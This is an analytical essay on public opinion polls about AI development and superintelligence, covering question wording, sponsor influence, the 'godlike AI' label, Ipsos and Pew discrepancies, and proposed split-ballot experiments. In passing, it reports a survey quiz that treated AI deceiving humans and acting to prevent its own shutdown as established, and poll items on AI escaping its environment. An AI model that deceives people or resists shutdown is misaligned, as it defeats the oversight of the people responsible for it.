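Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary the speed of development, so their experiment can't show whether people want to slow, pause or stop AI. The same method would work for testing the wording of the button question. Blue Rose could have told a random half of its respondents that the button stopped AI worldwide and the other half that it stopped AI only in the United States. In a second, independent random split, it could have told half that the stop was permanent and half that it would end once AI was proven safe. Each of the four resulting versions would go to about 500 people, but both comparisons would use every respondent. With 1,000 people on each side, the margin of error on the effect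 of either detail would be about 4.4 points. Offering some respondents strict regulation as a third option would test the effect of the question's biggest omission.

### The preference for caution over speed

In all of these polls, more Americans favour slower or more tightly controlled AI development than faster or less controlled development. Some questions arguably encourage cautious answers, but the result also holds for questions that include opposing arguments, a middle option or "not sure".

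*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll from December 2025 that asked registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage its risks and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. About eight in ten chose the careful approach and two in ten the rapid one. The question had no option for people who were happy with the present pace, which may be why both answers drew more support than in the AP-NORC poll. If the 27% who told AP-NORC that the pace was about right had split 16 to 11 in favour of caution, the two polls would have had almost the same result. It is also hard to oppose developing AI "carefully", so the 80% overstates how many people want AI to slow down. Even so, only a fifth of voters chose speed when the question mentioned competition with China, one of the most popular justifications for it.

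The size of the cautious majority is less certain because it depends on the other options offered. Within eight months, three pollsters found that about two thirds of Americans say AI is developing too fast. A majority supports stopping AI only when the alternative is to let it advance or to leave it unregulated.

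## Polls on superintelligence and the labels they use

Three widely quoted polls on superintelligence come from organisations that want governments to restrict its development. The Future of Life Institute presented one, run by the firm Bryson Gillette, in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). ControlAI, a non-profit focused on AI risks, published another in *2025 Poll Results* (2025). The AI Policy Institute commissioned the third and described its method in *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*.

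| Sponsor | Respondents | What the poll asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | Whether and how anyone should develop "superhuman AI" | 64% said never, or only once it is shown to be safe and controllable |
| ControlAI | 2,344 UK adults, 16–17 January 2025 | Halting the quick development of superintelligence | 73% in favour |
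| ControlAI | The same | Prohibiting "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% in favour |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,118 US voters, 2–6 September 2023 | Preventing superintelligent AI | 63% in favour |

The four figures are fairly close, but they measure support for different policies, and only the first poll is known to have given respondents a detailed definition.

### A long definition of superhuman AI

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces the description that respondents read. It defined superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The examples included making scientific discoveries that human researchers could not, running global shipping, designing better AI systems, and planning that could "outmaneuver human organizations", for instance in a military campaign.

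Respondents then read that companies including Meta and OpenAI intended to build superhuman AI, and that many researchers thought it could follow within months or even weeks of "expert-level AI", which the survey defined as autonomous systems that match skilled human experts at a wide range of tasks. Finally, they read that the development of superhuman AI was controversial, with proponents expecting "enormous benefits" and critics warning of "extreme risks".

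This introduction is fairly balanced, and it tells respondents much more than the word "superintelligence" alone would. Some details are alarming, particularly the military example and the transition within weeks. But respondents did not simply accept the description, since few of them thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, a view it attributed to many researchers.

The survey also asked whether six possible benefits were good reasons to develop superhuman AI and whether six risks were good reasons not to. Sixty-seven percent of respondents said solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop it, and 66% said the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to. If the questionnaire followed the order of Bryson Gillette's report, respondents gave their overall position just after considering both extinction and an end to disease and ageing,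 so it is hard to tell which way the order shifted their answers.

The question about extinction does not measure how likely people think it is. A respondent who considers extinction impossible could call it a bad reason not to develop AI, or could say it would be an excellent reason if the danger were real. The Future of Life Institute reports that the top reasons against development involved extinction, human enfeeblement and concentrated power, but all six risks scored between 61% and 66%, so their ranking means little.

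### Never, or not yet

The 64% combines 30% who thought superhuman AI should never be developed and 34% who would allow it after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Bryson Gillette classed another 16% as "bought in", meaning they favoured either normal business development or development as quickly as possible, and a further 16% as "ambiguous".

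The poll appeared alongside a public statement against superintelligence organised by the Future of Life Institute. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, describes the institute's demand as a prohibition until the technology is reliably safe and controllable and has "public buy-in". Bryson Gillette's labels, "bought in" and "not bought in", use the campaign's vocabulary. The 64% is reasonable evidence of support for a conditional prohibition, since both groups within it oppose development under present conditions. It is much weaker evidence of support for a permanent one, which only 30% clearly favoured. Some of the other 34% may expect companies to wait voluntarily and not want a law.

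The same people answered a similar question about expert-level AI; 57% gave one of the two cautious answers, and 17% said never. For superhuman AI, the share giving a cautious answer was only seven points higher, but the share saying "never" was 13 points higher. This suggests that many people's objections begin well below superintelligence.

The survey also included a quiz on what AI can already do, and 72% of high scorers gave a cautious answer on superhuman AI, compared with 49% of low scorers. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because the quiz counted it as correct that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, and people who worry about AI are more likely to believe both. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert tended to be more open to letting technology companies take part in decisions.

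Respondents rated each approach to development separately, so some supported conflicting ones. Heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among people who work in AI, yet 52% of them supported "unrestricted development".

### "Smarter than human" and other descriptions

ControlAI's summary of its British poll gives percentages in favour, but not the questions, the answer options or the percentages against. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that 60% of respondents would outlaw smarter-than-human AI, 63% would prohibit systems that can make themselves smarter or more powerful, and 75% would prohibit systems that can escape their environments.

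A superintelligence might well have all three abilities, so a campaigner could quote any of these figures as support for banning it. "Escape" implies that something has gone wrong, which may be why it produced the highest figure. "Smarter" describes an ability many people would welcome in a doctor or an engineer.

"Smarter than human" is also vague, because respondents disagree about whether AI has passed that point. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, last updated January 2024) lists three 2023 surveys that asked about this in different ways. The share of Americans who thought AI was already more intelligent than people was 6% in a YouGov poll, 10% in Rethink Priorities' April survey and 22% in a Morning Consult poll. If British opinion was similar, some respondents may have thought they were supporting a ban on products already on sale, while others were picturing something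 decades away.

The 73% figure depends on how people understood "halting the quick development" of superintelligence, which could mean stopping development or slowing it down. Someone who wants superintelligence in thirty years could reasonably agree, which may explain why the figure is 13 points higher than support for a prohibition.

ControlAI openly states in its summary that it champions or advocates most of the policies in the poll. It released the results with a statement from 16 British lawmakers, who called for binding regulation and said that superintelligent systems would "compromise national and global security". Andrea Miotti, its executive director, told Perrigo that nobody should pursue such systems until people know how to prove that they are safe. A question with that condition would have measured support for his position more directly than one about a prohibition.

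### The AI Policy Institute's questions

The 63% who supported preventing superintelligent AI in an earlier AI Policy Institute poll are easy to confuse with the 63% who preferred a ban to no regulation in its June 2026 survey. The later question did not mention superintelligence, and its ban could cover even a modest improvement on a current chatbot.

When the institute published its 2023 survey, it called the threat to humankind "alarming" and said it would advocate oversight of AI and of the development of superintelligence. One headline result came from a forced choice in which each option combined more than one idea. In the institute's summary, 71% said that AI's potential risks are greater than its benefits and that "we should err on the side of caution", while 29% thought too much caution would reduce the chance of those benefits. A voter who expects enormous benefits but still wants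 caution had no suitable answer. The institute nevertheless headed its press release with the claim that voters say AI risks outweigh benefits.

The institute defends simple wording in a note on another question, about releasing AI models openly. It avoided the technical term "weights", the learned numbers inside a model, because most respondents would not know it, and accepted a slight loss of precision. That compromise is sensible, but a short label for superintelligence leaves out much more.

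Small changes to a question can also make a pollster's own trends harder to interpret. In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute (2025) asked whether people were more excited about growth in AI "or more concerned", and 50% were concerned. By June 2026, the question ended with "more concerned about the risks" and included a "not sure" option, and the institute reported 56%. That rise barely exceeds the margin of error on the difference, which is about 5.5 points, and the new wording may account for some of it.

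Policy names can be loaded too. The institute used "guardrails," which suggests a simple protection that nobody would refuse, for the option that 78% of respondents chose over no regulation. An easy way to test the word's effect would be to call the same option "government mandates" for half of the respondents.

### How much depends on the sponsor

A sponsor can influence public debate without biasing a single question, simply by choosing which answer to publicise. The AI Policy Institute's July 2023 survey, as summarised by AI Impacts, offered four figures on roughly the same subject:

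- 82% wanted to go "slowly and deliberately".
- 72% wanted to slow AI's development and deployment.
- 62% agreed that stopping or significantly slowing AI progress would be good.
- 49% supported a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research.

The sponsor's choice of words doesn't explain every difference between polls. In mid-2023, three organisations asked Americans about the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction. In a YouGov poll, 55% agreed with it, compared with 59% in Rethink Priorities' survey and 70% in the AI Policy Institute's survey of voters. The sentence was the same, so the 15-point range must come from the samples, the answer options, the preceding questions or chance. AI Impacts marks the AI Policy Institute as a "pro-caution advocacy organization", but that description doesn't show which of these caused the higher figure.

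Surveys outside the three campaigns give some idea of which results depend on the campaigns. In June 2018, GovAI (2019) used YouGov to ask Americans about high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" better than the median human. According to AI Impacts' list, 31% supported developing it and 27% were opposed. More recently, Public First found that 23% of Americans thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea. The figure in Britain was 21%, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *2024 State of AI UK* (2024).

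Only a minority supports building such systems in each of these surveys, at 31%, 23%, 21% and, in the Future of Life Institute's survey, 16%. Opposition varies much more. GovAI found 27% opposed and the institute found 64%, but another 42% of GovAI's respondents neither supported nor opposed development. Many of them might have chosen "only once it is safe" if GovAI had offered that answer, which the institute counts towards its 64%. GovAI also described a less powerful system and ran its survey years before ChatGPT's release. Blue Rose's figure, for opposition to superintelligent agents, falls between the two at 45%.

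### Where "godlike AI" came from

None of these polls is known to have used the word "godlike". Its prominence in public debate owes much to Ian Hogarth, an AI investor, who published the essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" in the *Financial Times* in April 2023. Hogarth thought the acronym "AGI" failed to convey the enormity of what companies were trying to build.

Marcellus' *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* quotes the definition of "God-like AI" from Hogarth's essay, which is less extreme than the name. Hogarth describes "a superintelligent computer that learns and develops autonomously", understands its environment without supervision and can transform the world around it. He adds that nobody has built one yet. An engineer could accept most of this as a description of a very advanced system without thinking of a god.

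The rest of the essay uses more dramatic language. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) quotes the warning that such AI could be "a force beyond our control or understanding" and could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. Near the end of the *FT* essay, Hogarth imagines a system "capable of infinite self-improvement". He also calls people who expect AI to cure cancer and end poverty "evangelists", which extends the religious comparison from AI to its supporters.

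Other writers have since used the image to express distrust of the people promoting the technology or fear of the technology itself. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes an essay by James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, who mocks the idea that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, must bear "the terrible burden of creating God-like intelligence" to restrain it. He argues that such language helps a small group of technologists claim the right to decide everyone's future. The Week's *The god in the machine* quotes the neuroscience researcher Tamlyn Hunt, who warns that AI "gods" on their way to "godhood" would neutralise any defences people built into them.

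### What the word adds to a definition

A neutral definition of superintelligence compares a system's abilities with those of people. "Godlike" adds at least three other ideas.

One implication of the label "godlike AI" is unlimited power. Many people think of a god as all-powerful, so someone who reads the label may assume that nobody could ever switch the system off. But a system could outperform every scientist and still need electricity, factories and time to run experiments. Whether people could control superintelligence is one of the main points in dispute, and the label presupposes that they could not.

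The word "godlike" also suggests hubris. In stories, people who try to make or become gods usually come to a bad end and deserve it. A respondent who opposes "building godlike AI" may be condemning the project's arrogance without having any opinion about its risks.

The third is religious offence. Some believers consider it blasphemous to call a machine godlike, and may reject the system for that reason alone. Others associate God with wisdom and love, and could find a godlike machine more appealing than a merely superintelligent one. The average effect could therefore be small even if the word strongly influences both groups.

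The direction of the effect may also depend on the question. The word "superintelligence" probably lowers support for building such a system, but it could also make the system sound like science fiction and so seem less likely. Campaigners have some reason to avoid the word. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI risks on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. They measured the potential to mobilise people rather than agreement in a poll, but their result is a reason not to assume that the most dramatic language has the most effect.

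### The case for a vivid word

Supporters of the word "superintelligence" can reply that it accurately describes what some companies say they intend to build: systems that surpass people at nearly everything. Enthusiasts expect those systems to end disease, ageing and death. If that is the plan, "highly capable AI" is a poor description, because it also fits a good translation program. Respondents who picture such a program will approve of something different from what the companies intend.

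Public First found that 44% of Americans were unaware that leading AI laboratories aim to create superintelligence. A bland label would leave them thinking the question is about better chatbots, so it frames the issue too.

This is a good argument against bland labels, but it doesn't show that "godlike" should replace them. A pollster can convey the scale of the ambition by listing what the system could do, as Bryson Gillette did, and let respondents decide whether the system sounds godlike. The list should also include limits and uncertainties. If the label still changes answers after respondents have read such a description, the change comes from the word's associations rather than the facts it conveys.

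### Experiments on the language used for AI

The closest experimental evidence concerns anthropomorphic language, which attributes human abilities or characteristics to machines. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Americans recruited from Prolific between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, and then answered again. The analysis covers 815 people who passed a reading test.

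Four groups read neutral explanatory articles about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the systems that recommend films and products. For each technology, the researchers prepared two versions that gave the same content in different words. For language models, one group read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

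The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including views on AI's overall effect on society and fear of losing control of it. They compared the results using Bayes factors, which show how many times more probable the data are if the language has an effect than if it has none, or the reverse. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect for 12 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect for seven outcomes, weakly favoured an effect for one, and was inconclusive for five.

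A fifth group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. Their view of AI's impact on society became more negative, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. This figure measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change. Their confidence in safety testing also fell, with a Bayes factor of about 37. The evidence on whether they became more afraid of losing control was inconclusive.

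Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style, but their comparison has weaknesses. They tested the alarming articles by surveying the same people before and after reading, so some participants may have guessed what answers the researchers expected. The questions on safety testing also differed between the two surveys, and everyone received them in the same order, which could have produced part of the shift. The result for the question about society is more convincing because that question was identical both times.

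They cite two earlier experiments, on anthropomorphic descriptions and on calling a car's AI "trustworthy" or "reliable", that also found no overall effect on how people judged the products. They also cite 2025 work by Palm and others on the influence of risk-focused framing. The null results make it less likely that any colourful word will greatly change opinion. But people have long talked about computers "thinking", whereas "godlike" is unusual and carries a moral judgement. A label in a short poll question may also matter more than scattered phrases in several pages of explanation.

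### A test of "godlike"

A split-ballot experiment could measure the label's effect. Respondents would be randomly assigned to three groups and read the same short description of a system that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks, with one benefit and one risk of similar seriousness. Only the system's name would differ: "superintelligent AI" for one group, "highly capable AI" for another and "godlike AI" for the third. Everyone would then say whether developers should build it as soon as possible, under ordinary rules, only after showing that it is safe, or never, with "don't know" as a fifth option.

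The main result would be the difference between "superintelligent" and "godlike" in the share saying "never". To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

people. For a five-point difference near the middle of the scale, such as 47.5% against 52.5%, this comes to about 1,565 per group, or 4,700 in all. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people, divided into three groups, would reliably detect only a difference of about 11 points.

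Weighting can increase the number of people the experiment needs. The AI Policy Institute reports a margin of error of 4.2 points for its 1,007 voters, whereas a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.1. Its weighted sample is therefore about as precise as a random sample of 545. With similar weights, the experiment would need around 8,700 people. Comparing the groups without weights would avoid the increase, but the result would describe only the people in the panel.

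A fourth group could read about "all-powerful AI", which would require another 1,565 people. If "all-powerful" and "godlike" had the same effect, the suggestion of unlimited power would probably be responsible. If "godlike" had a larger effect, especially among religious respondents, offence or hubris would be a better explanation. The survey should ask about religion only at the end, so that the question doesn't bring God to mind.

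## Ipsos and Pew in 2025: two pictures of American opinion

The polls on superintelligence came from organisations with a cause to promote, but pollsters without one can also get conflicting results. In 2025 Ipsos, a market research company, found Americans almost evenly divided on whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. Pew Research Center, which takes no positions on policy, found that five times as many Americans were more concerned than excited about AI as were more excited than concerned. The subject of each question and the strength of its wording explain more of this difference than the middle answer Pew offered, which accounts for little of it.

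### The two questions

In an online survey between 21 March and 4 April, Ipsos (2025) asked roughly 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 74 how much they agreed or disagreed that "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 adults in June how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel.

| Pollster | Favourable answer | Middle answer | Unfavourable answer | Remainder |
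|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | Agree: 42% | None reported | Disagree: 41% | 17% |
| Pew | "More excited than concerned": 10% | "Equally concerned and excited": 38% | "More concerned than excited": 50% | 1% gave no answer |

Ipsos's report combines the degrees of agreement and doesn't list the full answer scale. The missing 17% are probably people who said "don't know" or skipped the question, since Ipsos gives this as one reason its totals can fall short of 100%.

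People often leave out Pew's large middle group when they quote the result. Pew's own report begins its key takeaways by saying that Americans are "much more concerned than excited". *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, an article in the online newsletter Second Raven, goes further and says that only 10% "said they were excited". Another 38% chose an answer that describes them as equally excited and concerned. Some of them may have felt neither, because Pew offered no other answer to people who don't care about AI.

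### Taking out the middle

Leaving out the middle group and the people who gave no answer changes Pew's result to 83% concerned and 17% excited. Splitting the middle group evenly changes it to 69% concerned and 29% excited. Ipsos's result is about 51% to 49% in favour of AI products whether its missing 17% are left out or split evenly.

Neither calculation reconciles the two polls. Even if all 38% of Pew's middle group had chosen "more excited", concern would still have led by 50% to 48%. The middle answer therefore can't explain why Pew found a clear lean against AI and Ipsos found none. It does affect the apparent size of the lean, since splitting the middle group evenly reduces the ratio of concerned to excited people from five to one to about 2.4 to one.

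A middle answer probably made more difference in some older polls. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* cites a 2018 report by Northeastern University and Gallup in which 77% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on work and life and 23% a negative one, leaving no neutral group. In the centre's own 2018 survey, 41% supported developing AI, 22% opposed it, 28% did neither and 10% didn't know. Leaving out the last two groups raises support to 65%, which closes two thirds of the gap between 41% and 77%. The questions also differed in substance, which may explain the rest.

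### Judgements, feelings and strong words

Ipsos's survey also included two statements about feelings. Of the same Americans, 64% agreed that AI products and services made them nervous and 28% disagreed, while 38% agreed that such products made them excited and 53% disagreed. People could agree with both statements. Anyone who did counts in both figures, so those who were only nervous must outnumber those who were only excited by 26 percentage points.

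The polls can be compared by subtracting the share of favourable answers from the share of unfavourable ones. A third pollster's survey, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), asked 1,128 American citizens that August for both a judgement and a feeling.

| What people were asked about | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unfavourable lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos: benefits and drawbacks of AI products and services | 42% | 41% | −1 point |
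| YouGov: benefits and drawbacks of AI for society | 25% | 36% | 11 points |
| YouGov: feeling positive or negative about AI | 24% | 38% | 14 points |
| Ipsos: feeling excited, feeling nervous (two statements) | 38% | 64% | 26 points |
| Pew: feeling more excited or more concerned | 10% | 50% | 40 points |

The first and last rows are 41 points apart. Within Ipsos's survey, the lead changes by 27 points between the judgement and the two feelings, with the same people and the same kind of question. On this evidence, asking about feelings accounts for about two thirds of the disagreement. The other 14 points come from everything else, including the middle answer, the samples and Pew's reference to "increased use".

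YouGov's results suggest a more specific explanation, which is that the words offered for feelings can be unequal in strength. Its respondents also gave both a judgement and a feeling, with a middle answer each time, yet the lead was almost the same on both questions. YouGov's words for the feeling were "positive" and "negative", which are about equally strong, whereas "excited" is much stronger than "concerned" or "nervous". Someone who is mildly pleased with a translation app isn't excited by it, but someone with mild doubts about AI can easily say they are concerned. People can also be concerned about something they judge favourably. A patient facing a routine operation may be far more concerned than excited, yet sure that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

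The two judgements in the table also differ, by 12 points. Ipsos asked about products and services, which people choose for themselves, while YouGov asked about society. Pew's respondents were also gloomy about AI's effect on society, with 25% rating its benefits as high or very high and 57% rating its risks that way. Acquiescence may also have raised the share giving Ipsos's favourable answer, since people could give it simply by agreeing. Without an acquiescence effect of the average size, about ten points, the result could have been 32% to 51%.

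Different samples are a less likely cause. Ipsos's panel was online and excluded people over 74, but its American respondents don't seem unusually fond of AI. *Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of Ipsos findings, includes a March 2026 release in which 66% of Americans thought AI development was too fast, close to the 63% that Pew found in February.

The trends are further evidence that the two questions measure different attitudes. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), 35% of Americans agreed with Ipsos's statement in 2022, so agreement rose by seven points in three years. Over roughly the same period, the share of Pew's respondents who were more concerned than excited rose by 12 points. If both questions measured the same attitude, the two shares should have moved in opposite directions. People may well have found AI products more useful while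 growing more uneasy about how many parts of life AI was entering.

### What people picture when they read "AI"

In February 2026 Pew asked 5,119 adults what type of AI first came to mind. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Robots and science fiction followed at 8%, then images and videos at 7%, and generative AI and language models at 6%. Fewer than 0.5% named driverless cars. Another 4% gave a negative opinion of AI instead of a type.

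In Ipsos's 2025 survey, 66% of Americans said they had a good understanding of what AI is, but only 44% said they knew which types of products and services use it, and 40% said they didn't. Since 83% took a side on whether those products have more benefits than drawbacks, at least 23% judged products they said they couldn't identify, and some of these judgements are probably non-attitudes.

On 30 October 2025, Second Raven put Ipsos's statement to 500 US adults, chosen to match the census, and then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been picturing. Most were thinking of tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and others of virtual assistants, fitness trackers or medical tools. In its article, Second Raven doesn't say who runs it or whether it sells such interviews, but it recommends them as a remedy for misleading polls, so it has an interest in showing that ordinary questions fail.

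The replication didn't reproduce Ipsos's result. Second Raven calls its figures "familiar", but 50% of its respondents agreed with the statement and 20% disagreed, a lead of 30 points compared with Ipsos's one. That difference is too large to be due to chance. Second Raven doesn't list its answer options, and many of the 30% who neither agreed nor disagreed could have chosen a middle answer. People willing to talk to an AI interviewer may also like AI more than others do.

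The interviews did reveal a sharp division. Among people who mentioned only AI's effects on individuals, such as saving time, 62% agreed that the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who considered its effects on society, such as job losses or surveillance, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. Second Raven concludes that what people were thinking about "entirely" determined their answers. That conclusion is too strong, because the study didn't randomly assign anyone to think about society. The interviewer asked for reasons only after people had answered, and someone who already disliked AI may have mentioned job losses to justify that view. The division also can't account for Ipsos's result. Even if all of Ipsos's respondents had thought about society, Second Raven's figures would predict 39% disagreement, slightly less than the 41% Ipsos found.

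Gottfried and colleagues provide a better measure of how much this distinction matters, because Pew put both questions to the same people.

| Expected impact of AI over the next 20 years | Positive | Equally positive and negative | Negative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On society | 16% | 31% | 40% | 13% |
| On you, personally | 23% | 27% | 31% | 19% |

Negative answers lead by 24 points for society and by 8 points for people's own lives. This 16-point difference is substantial, though much smaller than the 60-point difference between Second Raven's two groups. A person can reasonably expect AI to harm society but leave them unaffected, so when a question mentions neither society nor the respondent's own life, respondents have to decide which one to judge.

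### Swapping the word "AI"

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested the effect of terminology by asking 2,000 Americans which of ten technologies used "artificial intelligence (AI)", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics". Each respondent saw one of the four terms, chosen at random and not defined. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Topline questionnaire* gives the share who selected each technology.

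| Technology | AI | Automation | Machine learning | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistants | 63% | 67% | 59% | 45% |
| Google Search | 36% | 52% | 45% | 22% |
| Film and book recommendations | 28% | 45% | 38% | 18% |
| Driverless cars and trucks | 56% | 68% | 53% | 60% |
| Industrial robots | 40% | 65% | 37% | 68% |
| Social robots | 64% | 64% | 59% | 62% |

All ten technologies use AI or machine learning. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Additional data analysis results* reports that the term made a statistically significant difference for all of them except social robots. People who saw "AI" mostly thought of machines that talk to people or move on their own, and most didn't select Google Search or film recommendations. In a poll on the benefits of AI at that time, many respondents would probably have ignored the AI they used every day.

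Some of these low figures reflect carelessness more than ignorance. Almost a third of the people asked about robotics failed to select industrial robots, even though "robots" is in the name, and people who finished the survey unusually quickly or slowly tended to select fewer items. But carelessness can't easily explain the gaps between the four groups, because Zhang and Dafoe assigned the terms at random.

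In a separate experiment, the same respondents said whether they agreed that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" required careful management. Here the label made no detectable difference. Agreement was 84% for "AI" and 82% for each of the other two labels, and chance alone would produce a difference in average answers as large as the one observed about 15% of the time.

The two results are compatible. The first experiment measured what people think a term covers, while the second measured support for a principle that almost nobody rejects, so changing the label could hardly affect the answers. Respondents had apparently also read a definition of AI with five examples earlier in the survey, which would have weakened any difference between the terms. The second experiment is therefore poor evidence that labels don't matter for harder questions, such as whether a technology should exist.

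### What stays the same across polls

In early 2023, Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues repeated the statement about managing AI carefully for *Preliminary Survey Results*. The share of Americans who agreed had risen from 83% in 2018 to 91%, and the share who "totally agree" from 52% to 71%. They acknowledge in a footnote that a question like this "invites consent", which makes the 91% a weak measure of how much regulation people want. The rise is more informative because the wording stayed the same.

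Dreksler and colleagues' 2025 review of public opinion describes general support for careful management and regulation of AI, including at the international level. It also reports low to middling trust in technology companies, and often little more in governments. The evidence on whether people feel positive or negative about AI overall is mixed, and many people feel both. The review draws mainly on surveys from North America and Europe, most of them conducted before the latest advances in AI.

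Newer polls from Ipsos and Pew fit this pattern, largely agreeing where the review found agreement. In Ipsos's 2025 survey, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, and 33% trusted that companies using AI would protect their data. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use it responsibly. Ipsos reported in March 2026 that, despite this low trust, only about one in ten Americans wanted no regulation at all.

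The review also found that people expect AI to increase unemployment, but most people in North America and Europe don't expect it to replace them in the next few years. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In an Ipsos poll the same month, 6% of workers thought AI would replace their own job.

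Pew's question about concern and excitement has itself given steady results since 2023.

| Pew survey | More excited | Equally concerned and excited | More concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| December 2022 | 15% | 46% | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 10% | 36% | 52% |
| August 2024 | 11% | 38% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| June 2026 | 9% | 37% | 52% |

The only large change came in the first half of 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. The concerned group grew by 14 points, while the middle group shrank by 10 and the excited group by 5. The 2021 survey used slightly different wording ("artificial intelligence computer programs"), but the later surveys all asked the same question.

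Although the total has been steady since 2023, Park (2026) reports in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that concern is rising among younger people. Even when the wording of a question stays the same, people may no longer be judging the same thing. In 2018 only 36% of those asked thought Google Search used AI, but by February 2026, 60% of Americans said they read AI summaries at the top of their search results.
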